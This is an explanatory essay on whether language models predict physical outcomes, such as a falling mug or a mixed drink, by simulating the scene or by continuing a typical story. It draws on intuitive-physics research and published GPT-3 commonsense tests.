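# Do language models predict physical events by simulation or by stereotyped narrative?

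## The question, and how a language model makes a prediction

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text from the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them about physical events. Suppose someone types that a child has pushed a ceramic mug off a kitchen table, and asks what happens next. The model will answer that the mug falls and probably breaks. Researchers disagree about whether the model works out what happens to the mug or continues the story the way such stories usually go.

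One way to predict what happens to a dropped mug is to work it out from the physics. A mug that drops 75 centimetres reaches the floor at about 3.8 metres per second, whatever it weighs, and the damage depends on how abruptly the floor stops it. A tile floor might stop it within half a millimetre, at an average deceleration of about 1,500 times that of gravity. A thick rug that gives by a centimetre reduces that to about 75 times. Ceramic is brittle, so a ceramic mug probably cracks on the tile and probably survives on the rug, while a steel mug survives both with a dent at worst. A network could predict these outcomes without the arithmetic, using a rough sense of the height, material and floor and a rule that leads from them to an outcome. This is simulation, which means predicting from a representation of the scene and a rule for how it changes.

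A language model can also produce the words "it breaks" by following patterns in how people write. Mugs that fall in novels and in complaints about cats mostly break, presumably because writers seldom mention a mug that bounces. A network that had learned only this pattern would give the same answer without using the height or the floor. It would be following a stereotyped narrative, the usual course of events in texts of that kind. A third possibility, between simulation and stereotyped narrative, is a rule of thumb such as "ceramic things break when they fall", which uses one physically relevant feature and ignores the rest.

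### Tokens, probabilities and loss

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words, given the words so far. Strictly speaking, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but "Colosseum" takes four in one of Meta's Llama models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

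The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks a token, usually at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of fifty tokens takes fifty runs.

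A researcher with access to the probabilities can therefore learn more than the printed answer shows. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities of those two words after a suitable prompt. A researcher can likewise compare the probabilities of "breaks" and "bounces" after "The mug hits the floor and". A model that gives "breaks" a probability of 0.6 will often print the same word as a model that gives it 0.99.

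Training sets the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. At each position in a training text, the loss (the measure of error) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log *p*(next token | text so far)

If the network gave "broke" a probability of 0.8 and the next word in the text is "broke", the loss is 0.22, using natural logarithms. If the next word is "bounced", to which the network gave 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Training averages the loss over long stretches of text, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over what may be trillions of tokens.

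Suppose a passage occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "broke" 80 times and "bounced" 20 times. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls such proportions empirical next-token distributions. A network that gives "broke" a probability of 0.8 and "bounced" the rest has an average loss of 0.50 on these passages. The loss rises to 0.69 if the network gives "broke" 0.5, and to 0.64 if it is overconfident and gives "broke" 0.95. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the proportions in the text, regardless of what share of real mugs break.

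That holds for passages that recur. A prompt with more than a few details usually matches no passage in the training text, so the network has no proportions to copy and has to generalise. It could generalise from facts about ceramic and tile or from how stories about falling objects usually go, since the formula for the loss allows either.

### Base, assistant and reasoning models

Developers train current models in stages. Training on text alone, known as pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. When the prompt was an instruction to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model continued with another instruction, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. An unfinished sentence is therefore a better way than a question to get a base model's prediction about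 the mug.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further, first on instructions with suitable responses, and then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Reasoning models then get further training on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. The model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and training makes outputs that reach a correct result more probable.

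This last stage matters for the mug example because the model's written reasoning becomes part of the text. Once a reasoning model has written that the table is 75 centimetres high and the floor is tile, every later token can depend on those words. This lets the model keep track of a scene in writing. A base model that completes a sentence with one word has no such notes, so any tracking has to happen inside the network, in a single run.

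### Activations

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers, each of which revises it. Lincroft and colleagues call the vector at one layer and one token position an activation. Within each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions, but not later ones. In "The ceramic mug slid off the table onto the tile and", the vectors at "and" can therefore contain information from "ceramic" and "tile".

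A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but it computes new activations for every prompt. If a model that answers in one word represents anything about this particular mug and floor, it must do so in its activations.

### Why the ordinary mug cannot decide the question

Suppose a model that simulates would answer "it breaks" 95 times in 100 when asked about a ceramic mug dropped on tile, and a model that follows the stereotyped narrative would give that answer just as often. Seeing the answer "it breaks" then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 95/95, or 1, so the odds don't change. Asking about a thousand similar mugs wouldn't change them either.

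Answers in words make this worse because they are coarse. "It breaks," for example, doesn't specify where the pieces go. *DynaPix* (2026), which tests prediction in models that take both images and text, points out that a fluent continuation can name the event but leave out where each object ends up. A model can then get credit for describing the typical outcome instead of the outcome of the particular scene.

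Now suppose someone has tied the mug's handle to a hook at the table's edge with 30 centimetres of string. The mug will drop a short way and dangle, but the usual story about a falling mug still ends with pieces on the floor. Suppose a model that simulates the scene outputs "it breaks" 5 times in 100, and a model that follows the usual story outputs it 80 times in 100. A single answer of "it breaks" then multiplies the odds in favour of narrative by 16, and a single answer of "it dangles" multiplies the odds in favour of simulation by almost 5.

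The string example is a weak test on its own, because in most texts about string, the string holds things up. A predictor could use a rule of thumb like "tied things do not fall" to get the dangling mug right without considering any lengths. But if the string is two metres long, the mug hits the tile even though it is tied. To get both versions right, a predictor has to compare the length of the string with the height of the table, or use another rule of thumb that happens to give the same answers.

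An event is unusual for a language model if it is rare in the training text, which may differ from being rare in life. For example, few people have let go of a mug on a space station, but many have written about weightlessness. Jurafsky and Martin note that outsiders do not know the details of how companies train closed models, so a researcher can seldom be certain that a case is new to one of them. A wrong answer also does not prove that a model lacks any representation of the scene. The model may have misinterpreted the sentence, or represented the lengths correctly but compared them incorrectly. Because a single unusual case is weak evidence, the better tests use many.

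### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice mainly because it affects whether people can trust a model on physical situations that few have written about, such as a home-made hoist or a badly loaded trailer. The model's accuracy on familiar cases is some guide to how it will do on these only if it simulates the scene. If it follows the usual story instead, it may get them wrong, and its wrong answers will read as fluently as its right ones.

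Melanie Mitchell describes a medical example of the same problem in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network for classifying skin lesions did well on photographs like those in its training set, but it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because malignant lesions in the training photographs had more often had a ruler beside them. Testing the network's accuracy on similar photographs did not reveal this shortcut.

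In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that training text is full of events, actions and consequences, from which a model may well learn something about how the world changes. Zhu adds that a model can predict plausible sequences without having learned accurate dynamics, and that ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions when someone intervenes in an unfamiliar way or when the chain of events is long. The question now matters for robots as well as chat. Zhu points to recent attempts to control robots with general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude, and a robot in a real kitchen will encounter arrangements of objects that no one has described.

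### Minimal pairs, probes and interventions

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one word or detail, like the two mugs with 30 centimetres and two metres of string. Researchers choose a detail that should either change the outcome or leave it the same, then check whether the model's prediction also changes or stays the same. Linguists use this method to study grammar and word meaning. For example, *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tests models on sentences that differ only in the verb, which isolates the verb's contribution.

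A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the height of the table in the prompt, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on prompts it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) points out that decodable information "is not necessarily causally responsible for the model's behavior".

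Researchers can test whether a model uses particular activations, which are part of its internal activity, by intervening on them and seeing whether the answer changes. Lincroft and colleagues describe a version of this test called activation patching. They run a model on a prompt about which city the Eiffel Tower is in, then copy one activation from that run into a run on a matching prompt about the Colosseum, and the prediction moves from "Rome" to "Paris". In the mug example, researchers would copy an activation from the run with the short string into the run with the long one and check whether the prediction moves from "breaks" towards "dangles".

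Researchers can use minimal pairs on any model that accepts a prompt. Probes and interventions require access to the model's activations, so outside researchers mostly have to use them on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

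## What counts as simulation, in people and in machines

A simulation has a state, a transition rule and a way of reading the answer from the final state. The state is the set of facts about a scene that fix or constrain what happens next. The transition rule produces the next state from the current state and anything that someone does.

Suppose Anna puts a cup upside down over a ball on a table, then lifts the cup straight up. A crude state before the lift contains three facts: the table supports the ball, the cup surrounds the ball, and the mouth of the cup faces down. A crude transition rule is that a lifted object carries whatever it supports. The cup supports nothing, so in the next state the cup is in Anna's hand and the ball is still on the table. We can read the ball's location from that state.

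In symbols, with *s* for states, *a* for actions, *F* for the transition rule and *r* for the reading:

*s*₁ = *F*(*s*₀, *a*₀), *s*₂ = *F*(*s*₁, *a*₁), and so on, until answer = *r*(*s*ₙ)

The physics engines that move objects in video games work like this. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, describe an engine that computes the complete state of the world a small time step ahead from its complete state now, and repeats this until it has a whole trajectory. (Some writers on AI also call text predictors "simulators" because they can imitate many kinds of writer, which is a different use of the word.)

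### Four tests

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a formal definition that applies to any system with inputs and outputs. A world model, in their sense, is a set of possible states and a map φ that sends each input *x* to a state φ(*x*). A set of correct answers is consistent with the world model if each answer *y* depends only on the state:

*y* = *g*(φ(*x*)) for some function *g*

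In the cup example, *x* is a description in words, φ(*x*) is the arrangement of ball, cup and table together with what Anna does, and *g* maps that state to the ball's final position. The definition allows any *g*, even a lookup table with one entry per state. Simulation is the case in which *g* runs a transition rule and reads off the result. The definition gives two tests of whether a model's predictions depend on the state, and the transition rule gives two more.

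A model should make the same prediction from different descriptions of the same state. For example, someone could also describe Anna's cup as standing on its rim with a ball inside it before she picks the cup up. A model fails if it predicts that the ball stays on the table for one wording but rises with the cup for the other, perhaps because things inside cups usually move with them. Irrelevant details, such as the cup's colour, should not affect the prediction either. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models of that time, which take images as well as text, tended to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones.

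A model should also tell different states apart. When Anna lifts the cup, a ball inside it rises if the cup is upright but stays on the table if the cup is upside down. Two different states can still share the answer to one question. A rubber ball and a steel ball both stay on the table when Anna lifts the upside-down cup, but they would bounce to different heights if dropped. A good test therefore includes several questions about each state.

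Vafa and colleagues turn these two requirements into scores. They assign each state an arbitrary answer of 0 or 1, adapt a trained network to a small set of examples, and look at how it extends the answers to new inputs. They repeat this with many such sets. One score is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer, and the other is the share of different-state pairs that get different answers. Both are necessary, because a network that always answers 1 scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second. A network that predicted planetary orbits well still showed little sign of using the Newtonian state when the researchers adapted it to new tasks.

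A change to the state should change the predicted outcome in the right way. A model can make different predictions for an upright cup and an upside-down one and still be wrong about where the ball ends up. Suppose Anna slides a stiff card under the upside-down cup and holds it against the rim while she lifts. The card now supports the ball, so if she lifts the cup 30 centimetres, the ball also rises 30 centimetres. If the card is only lying beside the cup, the ball stays where it was.

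Gao and colleagues have a useful way to produce wrong answers for such a test. They run a computer simulation from the real starting state with a different action, or from a different starting state with the real action, and offer the results as options. For Anna's cup, one wrong option would show the ball where it would be if she had slid the cup sideways, so a model could not reject it just because it looks odd.

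Simulated steps should also chain, with each step starting from the state the previous one produced. Suppose Anna slides the upside-down cup 20 centimetres to the left, lifts it, turns it the right way up and puts it down where the ball started. The ball is now about 20 centimetres to the left of the cup. To get this right, a model has to use the ball's position after the slide when it predicts the lift. A researcher can ask about the whole sequence at once, then ask about one step at a time and paste each predicted state into the next prompt. The two answers should agree. Errors accumulate over a sequence, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently, gets ten steps right only about 60% of the time.

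### Laws, equations and remembered facts

A model can state a physical law without simulating anything. It may state Newton's second law correctly, since thousands of textbooks contain it, and still get Anna's card wrong. A model trained on enough sentences about cups and balls could also reproduce "the ball stays on the table" from memory, without representing where anything is, and it would probably get the card wrong too.

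Solving an equation is closer to simulation, but still distinct from it. For the mug that falls off the kitchen table, the formula √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *h* is the height, gives the speed at the floor in one calculation. A simulation might add 0.098 metres per second to the mug's speed every hundredth of a second, move the mug down at that speed, and reach the floor after about 39 steps. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) makes the same distinction, describing simulation as applying elementary physical rules repeatedly over short intervals rather than manipulating equations to reach a solution.

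The four tests do not reliably distinguish these methods, because a system with the right equations or a large enough set of good rules could pass all four. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023), which presents evidence that people have a mental resource specifically for physics, makes a similar point about people. Rules could be about as general as simulation if they covered physical behaviour across many kinds of scene. The tests are better at detecting a predictor that ignores the state or uses only one feature of it.

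A simulation can also be coarse. The one for Anna's cup had no coordinates, masses or forces, only facts about what supports and surrounds what. In *A resource-rational model of physical abstraction for efficient mental simulation*, Zhu, Hamrick and colleagues propose that people also simplify, by grouping objects into chunks when there are too many to simulate one by one.

Davis and colleagues argue that if the definition is loosened so that a model of a scene can leave things unspecified, simulation becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary logical inference. This is a fair objection to treating coarse simulation as evidence of a detailed physics engine. It matters less for telling simulation from stereotyped narrative, because logical inference about what supports the ball also depends on the state of the scene.

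### The physics engine in the head

*Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* (Hegarty, 2004) reviews experiments in which people worked out from diagrams how a machine would move. In one of Hegarty's own experiments, people looked at a diagram of a rope running over three pulleys and judged which way a particular pulley would turn when someone pulled the free end. They took longer to judge the middle pulley than the upper one, and longest to judge the lower one. They looked at the pulley they were judging and the parts between it and the pulled end, but not at the parts further along.

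Hegarty concludes that people animate a machine piece by piece, following the chain of causes. If they were watching a mental film of the whole machine, all three pulleys would turn at once and each judgement should take about the same time. Piecemeal animation resembles the chaining test because people use the motion of one part to work out the motion of the next.

Hegarty also describes a problem about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, with water up to the same level. People have to say which glass would pour first if both were tilted. Davis and colleagues report that 19 out of 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses got it wrong. People who closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass until they thought the water would pour were almost always right. They evidently knew something about pouring that they could use by acting it out but could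 not state.

Battaglia and colleagues made the idea precise enough to compare with data. They proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which resembles the engine in a video game but works from an uncertain view of the scene. Their program shifted the blocks in a tower at random by roughly a fifth of a block's shorter side, added a force no stronger than a light tap, and ran an ordinary physics engine to see which blocks fell. It repeated this many times and averaged the results.

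In the first experiment, 13 people rated 60 towers of ten blocks on a seven-point scale for whether they would fall. The average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the program's predictions, but at 0.64 with an exact simulation of the same towers, and people were right about the towers 66% of the time. One tower stood, though almost any small shift would have toppled it, and both people and the program rated it among the least stable.

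Another experiment works like the change test. The researchers showed people pairs of towers that had the same shape but different blocks marked as heavy. A heavy block weighed ten times as much as a light one. People changed their ratings when different blocks were heavy. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the predictions of a program that used the weights, and 0.63 with those of a program that treated all the blocks as equally heavy.

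In the last experiment, ten people imagined a table being bumped and said whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off. Some tables had barriers along their edges. When people had to consider bumps from any direction, the correlation between their answers and the program's was 0.89. It dropped to 0.68 if the program ignored the barriers.

Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict people's judgements from visible features, such as the number, height and position of the blocks. These features did worse than the physics engine in every experiment, which is good evidence against a simple rule of thumb such as "tall towers fall", at least for block towers. The researchers used the variation in each person's answers to estimate that a judgement drew on only about three to seven simulated runs.

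### The case against

Davis and colleagues argue that this account of human reasoning is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because people reach conclusions that simulation could not give them. Suppose an airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt inside, and the suitcase turns up three days later in another city, battered but still locked. Its owner knows that the shirt is inside from the rule that things stay in closed containers. Simulation could not show this, because nobody knows what happened to the suitcase during those three days.

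The account that people run a correct physics engine with a little noise is too strong, because they make mistakes that such an engine would not. People are bad at drawing the path of a pendulum's weight after its string is cut, but good at placing a bucket to catch it. They also make basic errors about balance beams, which follow the same physics as block towers.

Experienced people still make such mistakes. Davis and colleagues quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver. She knew that her own lead weight belt made her only just buoyant, but she once slipped into a harbour carrying three people's belts and sank.

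The most direct challenge comes from *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2020). In the study, 60 people watched short clips in which a pink sphere dropped towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. On average, people gave a 37% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. When asked about the same scenes at another point, they gave a 45% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would then end up on the grass. On average across the scenes, 72% of participants rated the combined event as more likely.

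This violates the rules of probability, and someone counting simulated outcomes would not do it. If the sphere lands on the grass in 37 out of 100 imagined runs, the cannonball can have hit it first in at most 37 of those runs, not 45. To check whether participants had misread "and", the researchers tested 180 more people with reworded questions, and the error persisted. However, *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* (2020) found it in some new physical tasks and not in others.

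*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), by the same group, reports other failures that are hard to explain if people are running a simulation. People routinely lose track of which object is which and often reverse the order of events when they predict what will happen. Davis and colleagues add that people watching ten objects often miss the addition or removal of one or two.

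### Simulation mixed with shortcuts

Supporters of simulation have replied that people may simulate only part of a scene. Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant, and they tested a model of this kind on the cannonball results. Someone asked only about the sphere may leave out the cannonball, and so miss the collisions that would knock the sphere onto the grass. The longer question mentions the cannonball, which brings it into the simulation. The two answers then come from different simulations, so together they need not obey the laws of probability.

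Battaglia and colleagues also point out that people's intuitions are often accurate when a task involves realistic motion or action. This fits the difference between drawing the pendulum's path and placing the bucket. But as Davis and colleagues reply, a theory that people simulate in only some tasks makes no general predictions until someone specifies which ones.

*A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 42 students saw pictures of cups containing marbles and judged how far each cup would have to tilt before a marble fell out. The pictures covered 54 combinations of cup shape, marble shape, marble size and filling height. People overestimated the angle for cups that pour at small angles, and so did a noisy physics engine. People underestimated it for cups that pour at large angles, an error that a weighted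 sum of the four features reproduced but the engine did not.

Li and colleagues therefore propose that people simulate for a limited time and then switch to a shortcut that goes from the initial scene to an answer without working through the states in between. A model combining the two methods matched people better than either method alone. This result is some evidence for the proposal, but people who avoided the ends of the answer scale would also overestimate small angles and underestimate large ones. A 2024 study by Balaban and Ullman, which Li and colleagues cite, also makes a limit on simulation plausible, since it found that people can track only one moving object in imagination.

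People also seem to take shortcuts when a scene offers an easy one. Davis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a bouncing ball and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. In some layouts, the ball had to pass through one target to get to the other. People answered correctly in those cases much earlier than a simulation model predicted. Sosa, Gershman and Ullman (2022), in *Combining mental simulation and abstract reasoning explains people's reaction time*, likewise account for response times with a mixture of simulation and more abstract reasoning.

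Researchers may disagree partly because they study different puzzles. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics*, observe that researchers who argue for simulation tend to use block towers, which are too irregular for simple rules, while those who argue for rules often use balance beams, where simple rules work well. They propose that people use both methods, choosing whichever gives a good enough answer with the least effort.

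Practice can also turn simulation into rule use. Hegarty describes people who began a series of gear problems by imagining each gear turning, noticed that neighbouring gears always turn in opposite directions, and from then on applied that rule instead.

### What language alone leaves out

Joshua Tenenbaum, who worked on both the block-tower and balance-beam papers, applies this research to language models in *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026). He argues that modelling the world comes before language, since infants and mice predict how objects will behave and act on those predictions without words. He cites work with colleagues at MIT in which even small language models captured much of how people process sentences, but fell far short on tasks that combine language with other abilities, such as causal reasoning and modelling the world. He thinks that learning patterns in text and hoping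 a world model emerges gets the order backwards.

His alternative is to use the language model as a translator. A reader told that tall stacks of red blocks stand in the middle of a table, and that short stacks, mostly red, stand at its edge, will expect a bump to knock off more red blocks than yellow. Tenenbaum and his colleagues had a language model turn descriptions like this into code that specified the state. A separate program, which supplied the transition rule, ran the code as a physical simulation. By averaging over a few translations and a few runs of each, they predicted people's judgements almost as well as in the earlier study with pictures.

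Researchers had written at least part of the code for such systems. In a newer prototype, the language model also helps write a small, temporary model for each situation. The team tested it on judgements about athletes, such as how strong someone is, given the results of several team races and that one competitor has a stomach virus. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model alone.

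These results show that a language model can extract a usable state from a written scene, which is half of what simulation requires. They do not rule out that it can also apply the transition rule. Tenenbaum's evidence on that point includes a January 2025 study in which models that take images struggled to judge whether block towers were stable. Those models are now old, and they had to interpret a picture before predicting anything.

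Agreement with people is also different from accuracy. The exact simulation in the block-tower study correlated at only 0.64 with people's ratings, so a language model that predicted every tower correctly would look unlike a person on that measure, even though it might be simulating.

### A fair standard for a language model

People don't simulate every scene, and they make mistakes when they do, so it would be unfair to require more of a language model. In Gao and colleagues' tests, people scored only 90% on a navigation task with several steps and 84% on predicting collisions between several objects. A shortcut also shouldn't count against a model when it is sound, as when the model concludes that the shirt is still in the locked suitcase.

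A fair test would use short scenes with few objects, whose outcomes most people predict correctly from the same written description. A model's predictions should stay the same when only the wording changes, and change correctly when the scene itself does, such as when the cup is upright or Anna adds the card. They should also stay correct over a few steps. Memory limits excuse fewer failures in a language model than in a person, because the model has the whole prompt available each time it predicts a token.

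The pattern of a model's errors, as well as their number, can help distinguish simulation from narrative. A model that simulates with limited capacity should do worse as the number of objects and steps grows, even if every step is ordinary. One that follows the usual story should do worse on unusual outcomes, even with one object and one step. The scene with Anna's card is short but unusual, while the one with ten slides of the cup around the table is long but ordinary. People may also find unusual scenes harder, so researchers need to give them the same prompts before treating such a difference as a sign of narrative.

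## What counts as stereotyped narrative

Suppose a story opens with a waiter carrying a tray of full glasses across a wet restaurant floor. Many readers will expect a crash. Real waiters seldom drop anything when they cross wet floors, and whether this one slips depends on his shoes, his speed and the amount of water. A model that follows a stereotyped narrative would predict a crash even if the waiter had rubber soles and was walking slowly.

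Word associations, scripts and genre expectations can all produce predictions like this, and in the waiter's case they disagree.

### Word associations, scripts and genre expectations

A word association is a tendency for certain words to occur near each other. "Wet floor" often occurs near "slip", so a model that relied on association alone would make "slip" more probable even after a sentence in which a waiter walks around the wet floor.

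Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020) report what looks like an example of stereotyped narrative in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They gave GPT-3 an unfinished sentence about what toy soldiers will probably do if someone breaks the glass bottle that holds them. GPT-3 turned the sentence into a multiple-choice question, with the options angry, sad, happy and scared, and then completed it with "be angry". Most soldiers in the training text are presumably people, and the word "toy" seems to have made little difference to the answer.

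Scripts are larger patterns that set out the standard order of events in a familiar situation, along with the people and objects usually involved. The computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how people understand stories. In the restaurant script, a customer sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Readers use scripts to fill gaps, so if Maria orders soup and later pays, they assume that she ate it. Someone relying on the restaurant script would predict that the waiter's glasses will reach the table.

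A script contains some physics because people do things in an order that works. For example, they boil the kettle before they pour the tea. A model that follows scripts will therefore often be right about physical events, at least when the story tells them in the usual order. But the script doesn't include everything its objects can and can't do. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) gave a later version of GPT-3 several prompts about a diner whose cold tomato soup has come without a spoon. In one answer, the model suggested asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, for a fork or a straw. Asking a waiter for a fork fits the restaurant script, but a fork doesn't hold soup.

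Genre expectations come from how writers choose details. Anton Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage unless someone is going to fire it. Most writers follow some version of this advice, so a detail in a story tends to matter later. The writer's mention of the wet floor is therefore a reason to expect a crash.

Such a detail can become the subject of the continuation, as it did with another of the 2022 prompts. Someone who needs flour for bread goes to the garage and finds a hat, missing for months, on top of the sack. In GPT-3's continuation, the person puts on the hat, goes inside, can't concentrate on measuring the flour, and finally gives up on the bread to sit and think about the hat. The hat has no effect on baking, but a story that mentions a lost hat turning up is probably about the hat.

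### A sum over kinds of document

The start of a text seldom settles what kind of text it is. The sentence about the waiter could come from a comic novel, an accident report or a training manual. The probability of a continuation *y* after a prompt *x* is therefore a sum over the kinds of document, *k*, that the prompt might belong to:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *p*(*k* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *k*, *x*)

The first factor, *p*(*k* | *x*), is the weight of each kind, meaning the probability that a text with this opening is of that kind. The weights add up to 1. The second factor is the probability of the continuation within that kind. Bayes' rule gives the weights, which are proportional to how common the kind is multiplied by how probable the prompt is within it:

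*p*(*k* | *x*) ∝ *p*(*k*) × *p*(*x* | *k*)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Someone with a bad cold absentmindedly adds grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing, and drinks it. Suppose that plain reports are 30 times as common in the training text as cautionary tales, but that a passage with these details is 70 times as probable in a cautionary tale. The odds are then 70 to 30 in favour of a cautionary tale, which gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If harm follows in 80% of such tales and 1% of such reports, the probability of harm is

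0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.563

or about 0.56. Harm is the more probable outcome, even though the plain reports almost never include it.

If the drinker adds bleach instead, and harm follows in 90% of plain reports, the probability of harm rises to 0.83 with the weights unchanged. Harm is the most probable outcome for both drinks, so comparing only the most probable outcomes would not show that the model distinguishes between them.

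The formula also allows a more exact definition of stereotyped narrative. In the invented example, harm follows in 80% of the cautionary tales whatever went into the glass. Once the kind of document is fixed, the details of the scene make no difference:

*p*(*y* | *k*, *x*) = *p*(*y* | *k*)

The plain reports don't work like this, since harm follows in 1% of those about grape juice and 90% of those about bleach. To reproduce those figures, a network would have to use some fact about the liquids, whether remembered or worked out.

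A single network could therefore have accurate information about grape juice and still predict harm. If an added heading made the passage look like a safety quiz and reduced the weight of the cautionary tale from 0.7 to 0.05, the probability of harm would also fall to about 0.05, even though the network's information about juice had not changed.

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) gives a similar account of how prompts work in GPT-3. A few sample translations can improve a model's translations by indicating the task and directing the model to knowledge already in its weights. They are not enough to teach it the vocabulary and grammar of a language.

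The sum follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it holds for any collection of text. A network could approximate the result without sorting documents into kinds or storing a weight for each.

### The cranberry juice tests

The scene with the two juices comes from the tests that Marcus and Davis published. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts in August 2020. He ran most of them twice, once with the program always choosing the most probable continuation and once with some randomness.

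In Marcus and Davis's cranberry prompts, "you" pour a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of bleach, suntan lotion, lubricant or grape juice, depending on the version. It looks OK, you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty. The prompt ends with "So you".

You drink the mixture in all of the most probable continuations. You end up in hospital after the bleach, the suntan lotion and the lubricant. After the grape juice, the text continues "You are now dead", followed by a moral about making sure you know what you are drinking. An earlier version of the grape juice prompt, which was missing a word, also led to death but without a moral.

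Marcus and Davis counted the three hospital endings as successes and the death as a failure. But together the four results make the successes look doubtful. A model that predicts harm after any accidental addition will be right about the bleach without using any information about bleach. GPT-3 also gave the worst outcome to the only harmless drink, whereas a model tracking the danger would have given it the mildest. The moral also suggests that GPT-3 was continuing a cautionary tale.

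The runs with some randomness were often milder. In the bleach version, you take two big gulps and it tastes OK. The suntan lotion makes the juice taste slightly funny, and the first sip with lubricant is fine. In the grape juice version, the drink tastes a little odd and you stop only because of the look on your brother's face. Each example is a single draw, so we can infer little about the probabilities from them, but they suggest that going to the hospital was not the only ending with a fair chance.

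Marcus and Davis may have made their prompts look more like fiction by first trying them on AI Dungeon, an adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They wrote many of the prompts in the second person because the game works better that way. Few factual reports about someone drinking bleach call that person "you", so in the formula, the word probably added weight to stories.

Across all 157 tests, Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They call these numbers "essentially meaningless", so the counts should not be read as a 45% success rate. They designed the prompts to be difficult, dropped those that AI Dungeon handled reasonably, and kept no record of how many they dropped. The list also includes near-duplicates, and they asked other researchers not to use it to measure progress.

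### Was death a good prediction?

Marcus and Davis explained the grape juice result in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator*, also from August 2020. They said GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" because similar wording often follows phrases about being unable to smell a drink, being thirsty and drinking it. They argued that the model had learned correlations between words and nothing about the world. A genuinely intelligent agent, they wrote, would have drawn inferences about whether the mixture was safe.

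Defenders of GPT-3 reply that its task was to continue a text. The cold and the failed sniff are in the passage to explain why the drinker doesn't notice that something is wrong. People who add grape juice to cranberry juice seldom write about it, and when they do, they don't mention their sense of smell. A human reader asked to guess the next line might well guess that the drinker falls ill.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a cleaner example in *My Bet* (2022). A later version of GPT-3 continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", although most people from Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander points out that Americans don't tell each other in English that they speak fluent English, so someone who mentions a language will probably name another one. When he rewrote the prompt as a general statement about the first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the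 model completed it with "English". The two prompts call for different predictions, one about what a person would write and the other about what is true. Richard Sutton makes much the same distinction when he argues that language models lack a model of the world.

This defence could be used to excuse almost anything, because for any strange continuation, someone can think of a joke, a dream or a surreal novel in which it would fit. The defence is testable only if it predicts that the answer will improve when the prompt no longer looks like a story but the physical facts stay the same.

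Marcus and Davis had already tried this by putting the grape juice scene under a heading that said some of the following actions were dangerous and others fine, then offering two options. GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture". This is weak evidence that it had the relevant information, because a random guess would have been right half the time. Repeating the quiz with bleach would be more informative, because a model that always chose the safe option would then get it wrong.

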